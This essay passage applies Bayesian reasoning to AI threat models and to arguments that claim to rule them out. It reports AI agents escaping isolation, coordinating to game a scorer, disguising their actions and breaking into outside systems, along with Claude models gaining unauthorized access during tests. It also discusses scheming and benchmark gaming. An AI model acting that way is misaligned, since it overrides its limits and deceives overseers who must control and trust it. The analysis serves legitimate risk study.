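Suppose scientists report a one in a billion chance of a catastrophe, but their argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total risk, and the case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Because almost all of it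 comes from the possibility of a flaw, the total would hardly change if the scientists had reported one in a trillion, or had called the catastrophe impossible.

The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. If the scientists had reported 10%, the same kind of doubt might raise the figure to 10.001%, a negligible change. The stakes must also be high, since an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth much study.

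### Where arguments go wrong, and how often

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a general theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculations correct)

A theory or model is adequate if it is accurate enough for its purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many problems, but not for the orbits of electrons.

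The theory, the model and the calculation behind an argument have each failed in practice. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay supplies additional heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

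Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields to estimate how common such mistakes are. One analysis they cite estimated that scientific journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a wrong dose can be fatal. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

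These rates support the claim that a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. They don't give a rate for risk assessments, because many rounding errors leave a conclusion intact and a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. The rates are even less informative about arguments over threat models, which often contain no calculation to check. The theory is probably the weakest part of those arguments, because it concerns AI systems and societies that do not exist yet.

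### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One worry was that a collider could produce a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. One influential analysis put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York below two in a billion per year of operation.

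That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The analysis did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

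The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, raised a similar fear about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. A 2003 safety report relied on *Hawking radiation*, a predicted process by which small black holes evaporate, but a year later a pioneer of the theory questioned it. A 2008 analysis used several arguments to conclude that there was no significant risk.

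Ord and colleagues focused on how small the second term of their formula had to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society tolerates at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, this term, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and they wanted experts from outside physics to join a further assessment.

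Johnson goes further and uses the error rates above to suggest a chance of roughly one in 10 or one in 100 that the safety assessment was wrong. That seems too high, since it treats copying errors as fatal flaws. His account of how the physicists reasoned is more troubling. John Ellis, a theorist at the laboratory who worked on one of the safety reports, called the reviews a "foregone conclusion", and another senior figure said officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero. Experts' defence of a conclusion is little evidence for it if they would have defended it whatever they found.

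The Large Hadron Collider's safe operation since then doesn't settle the dispute. Someone who put the risk at one in ten million and someone who put it at zero both expected the Earth to survive, so the Bayes factor between their views is almost exactly 1.

### An argument that takeover is impossible

Suppose an adviser gives the hypothetical government an argument that takeover is impossible. Here X is the claim that the takeover model is true, and P(X | A) is zero. The government thinks the argument is sound with probability 0.8, and if it is unsound, the government would keep its original credence of 10%. Its credence in takeover becomes

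0 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02

At a credence of 2%, Spread is the best policy, with an expected risk of 4.1% against 4.4% for Mix. If the government trusted the argument half as much as its author does, giving it a 0.5 probability of being correct, it would keep a credence of 5%. Mix would then be narrowly best, at 5.1% against 5.2% for Spread. The best policy switches at a probability of about 0.57. All these numbers are illustrative.

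An argument can have a 20% chance of failing even if each of its parts looks strong. For example, if its theory and its model each have a 90% chance of being adequate, and its reasoning has a 99% chance of being free of slips, the argument has about an 80% chance of succeeding.

The higher the stakes, the surer we must be that the argument is sound. If a takeover is 8,000 times as bad as the other catastrophes, a credence of one in 180,000 is enough to rule out Spread. The adviser's argument could make Spread the best policy only if the argument had less than a one in 18,000 chance of being unsound, and few philosophical arguments, if any, are that reliable.

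The government can also check its 0.8 trust in the argument by working out how strong the equivalent evidence would have to be. Lowering its credence in takeover from 10% to 2% takes a Bayes factor of about 5.4 against takeover, so an argument this persuasive would have to be about 5.4 times as likely to appear if takeover is false as if it is true. If clever people with a stake in the answer would have produced one either way, 0.8 is too high.

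### Doubt in both directions

Ord and colleagues agree with the objection that uncertainty about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it. Doubt raises a probability that an argument has put close to zero, because almost any alternative estimate is higher. By the same reasoning, it lowers a probability of doom that an argument has put close to one. Suppose a second adviser argued that the takeover model was 99% certain to be true. If the government gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound, and would put the model at 10% if it were not, its credence would be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 54.5%.

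That is far below 99%, but more than high enough to make Restrict the best policy. The threshold is about 11.8%, and the government starts at 10%, so even a 2% chance that the second adviser is right would be enough. The government's 10% presumably already reflects the familiar arguments for takeover, so only a new argument should change it. Otherwise the government would count the same arguments twice.

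A more serious difficulty is that P(X | not A), the fallback credence, is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has a good idea of its value for the collider. In the example, the remaining credence is proportional to it. If an argument is 80% likely to be sound, a fallback credence of 1% leaves 0.2% for takeover, while one of 25% leaves 5% and makes Mix the best policy, so two officials who agree about the quality of the argument could still choose different policies.

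The fallback may also differ from the government's credence before it heard the argument. Suppose the adviser reasons that AI systems can never have goals of their own. If that is false, the government should think takeover more probable than it did at the start. A fallback of 20% would leave a credence of 4%, still just low enough for Spread.

Some readers worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel. This reply is reasonable for the pencil but doesn't help the adviser, because others have described in detail how a takeover could happen.

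The formula also applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept the reported probability of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that one in a million is right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

### Further arguments and shared errors

A second argument reduces the remaining doubt if it could hold even if the first fails. The 2008 analysis of black holes worked this way. Its first argument was that several physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. If they don't, a dangerous black hole would have to lose its electric charge quickly, because otherwise cosmic rays would already have produced harmful ones. But known physics suggests that a black hole that doesn't decay couldn't lose its charge either. If that is wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed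 white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

How much such a series helps depends on whether the arguments fail independently. If the government had two independent arguments against takeover, each 80% likely to be sound, there would be a 4% chance that both fail, and its credence in takeover would fall to 0.4%. Seven such arguments would lower that credence enough to make Spread the best policy even if a takeover were 8,000 times as bad as the other catastrophes.

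Now suppose all the arguments depend on one premise, which has a 10% chance of being false. Two arguments, each still 80% likely to be sound, would then both fail about 11% of the time and leave a credence of 1.1%. The adviser could add any number of such arguments, and the credence would never fall below 1%.

Arguments about AI often share premises. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated research to advance gradually and audits and fail-safes to keep people in charge. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would refute the first claim and might defeat those safeguards. The number of arguments against a model is therefore less informative than the number of different premises that would have to be false for all of them to fail.

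Ord and colleagues recommend having other researchers repeat the calculations, deriving the same risk from different theories, and having a "red team" of critics try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" assesses it. They think these methods could often cut the probability of error by several orders of magnitude. That is plausible for calculation errors, but a red team with the same background assumptions as the blue team would probably overlook the same gaps.

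### Models nobody has thought of

Some people argue for a model by eliminating its rivals. Suppose an analyst argues against the takeover and erosion models and concludes that AI must be a normal technology. Even if both arguments are sound, the conclusion follows only if the catch-all is false too.

The philosopher Abner Shimony thought the catch-all should start with a fairly high probability. Salmon summarizes Shimony's reasoning in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*. The hypotheses of serious scientists sometimes succeed, so none of them should start with a probability near zero. But science is difficult, and in many past disputes nobody had conceived of the theory that eventually won. In the nineteenth century, physicists argued over whether light was a wave or a stream of particles, and neither theory could explain the dark lines in the spectrum of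 sunlight. Those lines later helped overthrow classical physics.

Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, turned this observation into a general argument about *unconceived alternatives*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he argues that scientists have repeatedly known of only one or a few theories that fit their evidence, and later scientists have found radically different theories that fit it equally well. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have such rivals too.

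Philosophers dispute how much follows from this history. Philip Kitcher responds to worries about unknown rivals by saying that critics should produce one, and then scientists will consider it. Lyons, in *A Historically Informed Modus Ponens Against Scientific Realism*, contends that Stanford's argument in its present form does not threaten the view that successful theories are true. But even if the argument fails for well-tested physics, it can still matter for threat models, which are younger and have passed far fewer tests. The fullest statements of the erosion model described above date only from 2024 and 2025, so a list of threat models made ten years earlier could easily have left it out.

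### Why the catch-all has no clear likelihood

As the coin example showed, Bayes' rule can't update a catch-all that gives the evidence no definite probability. In a 1962 discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (Error Statistics, 2015), the statistician Leonard Savage suggested completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". George Barnard asked what the probability of heads was under that hypothesis. Savage had already conceded that such probabilities would be vague, but thought "something else" was usually very improbable.

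Salmon explains that the vagueness won't go away because the catch-all combines every hypothesis that nobody has proposed or taken seriously. Some of these hypotheses make the evidence certain and others make it impossible. Averaging the probabilities they give the evidence would require guessing the future course of science.

Suppose the government in the example reserves 10% for the catch-all and reduces its other credences in proportion, to 9%, 27% and 54%. It then observes the quiet years, with the same likelihoods as before. The catch-all's posterior probability could be anywhere from 0% to 19%, depending on how probable those years are under it. The credence in takeover varies only between 1.8% and 2.2%, and the odds of takeover against normal technology are 1 to 30 in every case.

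Salmon therefore proposes comparing theories only by the ratios of their probabilities, which don't depend on the catch-all. Lindley similarly answered Barnard that a reported probability is conditional on the listed hypotheses, and that statisticians can add a new hypothesis if somebody thinks of one. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) notes that adding a model leaves the ratios among the old ones unchanged.

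Barnard objected that probabilities conditional on different lists of models are not comparable. If a second government had never heard of the erosion model but otherwise agreed with the first, it would report a credence in takeover of 14.3% instead of 10%. The two would seem to disagree about takeover, although both think it one sixth as probable as normal technology. Governments and researchers can avoid this confusion by publishing the list and the odds along with the percentages. But the odds alone don't give an expected loss, so a policymaker still has to decide how much weight the whole list deserves.

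### Adding a model after the evidence is in

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed these ideas into what they call "open-minded" Bayesianism. A reasoner always keeps a catch-all hypothesis but gives it no definite probability. When somebody proposes a new model, the reasoner takes its prior out of the catch-all, works out how well the model would have predicted the existing evidence, and rescales the other probabilities without changing their ratios.

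They illustrate this with a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which favours the careless kitchen over the careful one by 3.2 million to one. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 times, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives contamination the same prior as a careless kitchen, it is 3,125 times as probable after the tests.

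If every model on the list fits the evidence very poorly, that is a reason to look for a new one. This is risky because people can always invent a model that fits past evidence perfectly. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded bayesianism* (2022) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version of open-minded Bayesianism loses the standard guarantee that if a Bayesian considers the true hypothesis, her predictions will eventually agree with it. An endless supply of false models, each tailored to the data so far, could keep misleading her. The paper offers a version that restores a form of the guarantee by giving a new model no special credit for evidence that came before it.

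This stricter rule seems sensible for threat models. If an analyst waits until after the quiet years to invent a kind of takeover in which nothing happens until later, those years should not count as a successful prediction. The drawback is that the inspector would have to run more tests before she could blame her strips. She can do that in minutes, but a government might wait years for new evidence about AI.

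Reserving probability for the catch-all can also change which policy is best, even before anyone specifies a new model. With 10% reserved, Mix is still best if unknown dangers are equally likely under every policy. Restrict would be better than Mix if it made those dangers more than 2.7 percentage points less likely than Mix does. Spread would have to make them more than 8.1 points less likely.

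## Two claims that evidence has ruled out a model of AI risk

Some people say today's language models behave too well for the takeover model to be true, and others say AI has advanced too fast to be a normal technology. Both claims depend on a premise about what the rejected model implies for the years and AI systems we have seen so far, and that premise is usually less certain than the observation.

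### Auxiliary assumptions and the Duhem–Quine problem

A threat model alone doesn't imply a prediction about any particular observation. Working out what the takeover model implies about present AI systems, for example, requires an assumption about how capable a system must be before its misalignment shows. Philosophers call this an *auxiliary assumption*. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that experiments always test a theory together with its auxiliary assumptions, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all our beliefs in 1951. If a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of its auxiliary assumptions must be false, but logic doesn't show which.

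Astronomers saw both outcomes in the nineteenth century. Uranus drifted from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, so they questioned the assumption that they knew every planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury drifted too, so they looked for another unknown planet. There was none, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually replaced Newton's.

In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of the evidence under a model is an average over its auxiliary assumptions, each weighted by its probability if the model is true. The example's calculation for E, the quiet years in which AI is widely used and no system attempts a takeover, already averaged over how patient a misaligned AI would be. But its likelihood of 0.1 under takeover is right only if misalignment would already show in present systems. If it would show only in more capable ones, quiet years are as probable under takeover as under the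 other models, so the likelihood is 0.5. Suppose the government gives these two possibilities even odds. The likelihood is then 0.3, and its credence in takeover becomes

0.10 × 0.3 ÷ (0.10 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 6.25%

instead of 2.2%. Mix is the best policy again, with an expected risk of 5.3%, compared with 5.6% for Spread. To prefer Spread, the government would have to be more than 75% sure that misalignment would already show.

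An uncertain auxiliary assumption also limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose the assumption has probability *q*, and that without it the evidence is as probable under the model as under its rivals. Then

Bayes factor against the model ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − *q*)

even if the evidence would be impossible with the assumption. The limit is 2 at even odds, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. In the example, the Bayes factor is about 1.7. A chance that the reasoning is unsound, or a decision to temper the likelihoods, would reduce it further.

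The quiet years also lower the credence in the assumption that misalignment would show in present systems. Someone who holds the takeover model and began with even odds on that assumption should now give it only a one in six chance. This adjustment is legitimate because she has also lost some credence in takeover. She could have avoided that loss by insisting from the start that misalignment would show only in later systems, but then she couldn't treat misbehaviour in present systems as a sign of takeover.

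### The case against takeover from well-behaved models

Early writers on AI takeover often imagined an AI that causes a disaster by following an instruction, because nobody has managed to write human values into it. In a 2023 online essay, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made this problem look much easier. Given a description of a situation, he argued, GPT-4 could usually identify what most people would think right, so developers had something close to a usable way to judge outcomes. He thought people who had expected this to be very hard to build should admit their surprise.

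Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values, and had doubted only that developers could make it care about them. An AI has to understand people to deceive them, so good understanding is about as likely under the takeover model as under the normal-technology model. Barnett had anticipated this reply and said that his argument was about specifying values, not understanding them. A usable judge does remove one obstacle to safe AI. But an AI can answer ethical questions well and still act on other goals, so good answers are weak evidence against takeover.

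Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed a different part of the case for takeover in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were responding to the argument that training that rewards good behaviour is more likely to produce a schemer than an honest system. According to this argument, an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers don't change it, and very few of those goals are the ones its developers wanted. Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. For any set of training examples, far more functions fit the examples but fail on new cases than fit both, yet networks regularly succeed on new cases.

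Evan Hubinger, who had defended a counting argument, replied that one should count the algorithms a network could implement and give simple ones more weight. Counting this way does not imply that networks fail on new cases, and he thought it still favoured schemers. Researchers have not settled whether deceptive algorithms are simple enough for training to find. But even if Belrose and Pope were entirely right, they would only have removed a reason for believing in takeover. If the counting argument had raised the government's credence from 5% to 10%, dropping the argument would return the credence to 5%.

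Their argument needs support from how AI systems behave, and until 2026 much of that behaviour was reassuring. Even the essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* lists several kinds of misbehaviour that current systems generally do not show. For example, they usually admit mistakes when asked directly, and they don't use unrelated conversations to funnel money to causes they like. Commenters argued over the list. One pointed to experiments in which models had gamed their training, and another answered that researchers had set up those experiments to make gaming unusually easy.

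*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. In all four, Claude was taking a cybersecurity test and had wrongly been told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

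This rate is low, but it is evidence about takeover only if the search would have detected the relevant behavior. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The larger search looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have found an AI that was behaving well while it waited for an opportunity. Test scores have a similar weakness. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

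### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, since it used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

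A critic might cite this agreement as evidence against the takeover model, but whether it is depends on why the AI systems were safe. If training had reliably given them good goals, that would be strong evidence against the takeover model. If they were safe because they couldn't have succeeded at a takeover, their safety is what the takeover model predicts for weak systems, and the Bayes factor is close to 1.

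Anthropic's argument depends on the same thing. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely. Among the limitations, it lists that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Experience with earlier models is good evidence about later ones only if neither happens.

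Safety that rests on limited capability is also temporary. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on limited capability when Anthropic's strongest models were Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A year later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was still low for the models of July 2026, but that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

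### The incidents of 2026

By the summer of 2026, "well-behaved" no longer described every leading model. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and formed teams to cheat on their test. About 700 of them worked together on the attack. Most of those were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and agents disguised what they were doing in about 7% of the transcripts.

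The disguises are relevant to the claim, from the list of misbehaviours not yet seen, that current systems don't strategically cover up their mistakes. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but the same methods could have misled a human reader. Cotra thinks the incident is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. Nobody has a scale for that distance, so the estimate is best read as a report of how surprised a well-informed investigator was.

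The incident persuaded some people who had not held the takeover model. Gans (2026), an economist who had been on the optimistic side, had argued for waiting for evidence of harm before restricting AI, and in *It's worse* he wrote that the evidence had now come. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, place the incident in a series that began in May, when agents started to break loose within OpenAI, and reached other companies in July.

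Kapoor and Narayanan, the two scientists behind the normal-technology model, interpret the incident differently. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they call it primarily a security failure that known methods of control would have prevented, although they accept that control will take much more investment as agents improve. They also think the incident supports their view that AI develops continuously, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

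Continuity does little to distinguish the models, however. In its reply to their original essay, the AI Futures Project agreed that AI research would automate gradually and wrote that its own forecasts contain no discontinuities. It compared them to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The models disagree about how fast AI will progress and whether people will have time to react after each warning, and Cotra fears that this warning may be the last.

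Companies' explanations also deserve some suspicion. According to a list of criticisms quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Claude's behaviour is less alarming because it was falsely told it was in a simulation, but we still don't know what it would have done if it had known the truth.

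The strength of the Hugging Face incident as evidence for takeover depends on the auxiliary assumption that cheating on a test has the same source as seeking power. Suppose the incident was four times as probable under takeover as under the other models if the assumption is true, and equally probable under all three if it is false. If the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, the Bayes factor is 2.5. A government that started with 10% credence in takeover and saw only this incident would move to 21.7% and choose Restrict. If it gave the assumption only a 10% chance, it would move to 12.6%, still just enough for Restrict, but partly because the invented starting credence is so close to the threshold. A few companies run most such tests, and further incidents with the same causes should add much less evidence.

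### Whether failures are coherent or random

A takeover requires an AI system to pursue a bad goal consistently, so some researchers have studied whether AI systems fail consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that recurs in every attempt, like shots that all land left of a target. *Variance* is the part that changes between attempts, like shots scattered around the target. The paper calls a model incoherent to the extent that its errors come from variance.

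Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning and longer action sequences made failures more incoherent across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers therefore expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal. If they are right, a crucial auxiliary assumption of the takeover model fails, namely that more capable systems will act more like single-minded agents.

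A model's average error may be weak evidence about its goals. Someone who can't solve an equation will guess differently each time, whatever her goals are. The takeover model is about the unusual cases in which a system has the wrong goal and is able to achieve it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked on a shared project for days, and the group could continue even when individual agents failed. One incident can't refute a pattern measured across many tasks, but it shows that systems can make scattered errors on average and still misbehave in an organised way in extreme cases.

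A Bayes factor of about 1.5 against takeover seems reasonable for the experiments. A factor above 3 would need a much better argument that average errors predict extreme ones. Together, the experiments and the scarcity of incidents before 2026 might have reduced the estimated odds of takeover by a factor of two or three, but the incidents of 2026 could cancel most of that reduction.

### Fast progress and the normal-technology model

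Much evidence supports the second claim's premise. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

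| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
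| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a famous problem by December 2027.

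*AI 2027*, the best-known story of takeover, did comparatively well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they combine the predictions. Todd cites a figure of 70–90%, but it also comes from the AI Futures Project. Revenue was ahead of the scenario. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

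In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the normal-technology model, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument for slow impact would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because people would still have to build products and adopt them. They published this in 2025, so they did not invent it to explain away the mathematical results of 2026. A critic who treats a mathematical proof as a refutation of their model has to assume that fast progress in methods soon brings fast effects in the wider world, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

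Adoption has so far been closer to their account. Census Bureau survey figures, reported by *Fortune* in December 2026, showed that a quarter of US businesses used AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. The revenue figures are evidence against their account, since customers don't pay $100 billion a year for something they hardly use, but that is only about 0.3% of the size of the US economy.

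The AI Futures Project discounts slow adoption across the economy, because an AI company can speed up its own research before any hospital or factory adopts AI. Each side has therefore said in advance that the evidence most favourable to its opponent does not test its own model. Both are entitled to do so, but the rest of us then learn less from either kind of evidence.

### What the fast progress is still worth

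A model can be compatible with fast progress and still make it improbable. Narayanan and Kapoor expected research to be automated gradually, and they thought AI could far surpass people, as it does in chess, on relatively few real-world tasks. In 2026 they admitted that they had underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. That progress was unexpected under their overall view, even if their central argument allowed for it.

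Suppose the government returns to its original credences and judges that progress this fast had a probability of 75% under takeover, 50% under erosion and 25% under normal technology. Suppose it also judges that adoption this slow had a probability of 60% under the first two models and 90% under normal technology. The table shows the result. All the numbers are again invented.

| Threat model | Original credence | After fast progress | After slow adoption too |
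|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Erosion | 30% | 40% | 33.3% |
| Normal technology | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The combined evidence favours takeover over normal technology by a Bayes factor of 2. The normal-technology model is still the most probable of the three, so the claim that progress has refuted it is wrong. But the government should now choose Restrict, with an expected risk of 7.2%, instead of Mix, with 7.9%. A critic who exaggerated the strength of the evidence could therefore still be right that policy should change.

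Kapoor and Narayanan's other concessions are probably more damaging than the mathematics. Their original essay held that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that companies have commercial reasons to control it. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing at a leading company. They now write that they paid too little attention to the risks of development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also accept that agents can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Such attacks can cause harm even if the victims have not redesigned their workplaces.

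The model's proponents have dropped some auxiliary assumptions and kept the rest. This is reasonable, but the revised model should get no credit for predicting an incident that led to the revision. The original assumptions made such an incident less probable, and credence in the model should fall accordingly.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that evidence could prove wrong. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance at both tasks.

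The gap in forecasting has been closing. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the best language model on its ForecastBench test, with a Brier score of 0.081 against the model's 0.101. The Brier score is the average squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. If the trend continued, language models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. But the prediction was about outperforming good teams, so matching them would not refute it, and ForecastBench covers many questions that are not geopolitical.

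The evidence on persuasion is less direct. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while either a language model or a human, who was paid for succeeding, tried to influence them. The model was more persuasive than the humans, including when it argued for wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money. This is a better test than asking people whether they have changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the sums were small and that being misled about a quiz question is different from knowingly acting against one's interests. They had already criticised an experiment in which the most participants could lose was a £20 bonus.

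They admit that the predictions need to be more precise, since it is unclear how much allowance to make for people's poor calibration or limited patience. Without an agreed margin, a small win for AI would probably change neither side's view. Large and repeated wins over expert teams would be more serious, because they would undermine the reason given for thinking that people will stay in control. Even then, they could answer that people can use an AI's forecasts themselves. To refute them, one would also have to assume that AI systems, or their owners, would keep the advantage.

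### Tests for a ruling-out claim

Anyone who hears that evidence has ruled out a threat model can ask for the following:

- A prediction that people who hold the model made before the evidence came in, or at least one that they would accept as theirs. Barnett's dispute with Yudkowsky was largely about whether such a prediction existed.
- The auxiliary assumption that connects the model to the evidence, with a probability. If its critics are only 80% sure of the assumption, the Bayes factor can't be above 5 on the terms set out earlier.
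- A likelihood under the rival models too. Nearly everyone failed to foresee the mathematics of 2026, so the surprise by itself favours no model.
- A statement of what the opposite observation would have shown. If good behaviour is evidence against takeover, bad behaviour has to be evidence for it. Gans passes this test, because he had argued for waiting for evidence and changed his mind when he thought it had arrived.
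- A check on whether the search would have found contrary evidence, as with Anthropic's transcripts.

The claim should also be strong enough for the decision. If a takeover is 8,000 times as bad as the other catastrophes, the government needs a Bayes factor of about 20,000 against takeover before Spread becomes the best policy. A single piece of evidence could be that strong only if the government were at least 99.995% sure of the auxiliary assumption.

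## Combining the judgements of experts who hold different models

So far, the hypothetical government has had a single credence in each model. In practice it would get its credences from advisers, who disagree even when they have seen the same evidence. An *opinion pool* is a rule that combines several people's probabilities into one. The two most common pools can lead to opposite policies from the same advice.

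### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

A *linear pool* is a weighted average of probabilities, with weights *w* that add up to 1:

pooled probability = *w*₁ × probability₁ + *w*₂ × probability₂ + …

A *geometric pool*, also known as a logarithmic pool, multiplies the advisers' odds after raising each to the power of its weight:

pooled odds = odds₁^*w*₁ × odds₂^*w*₂ × …

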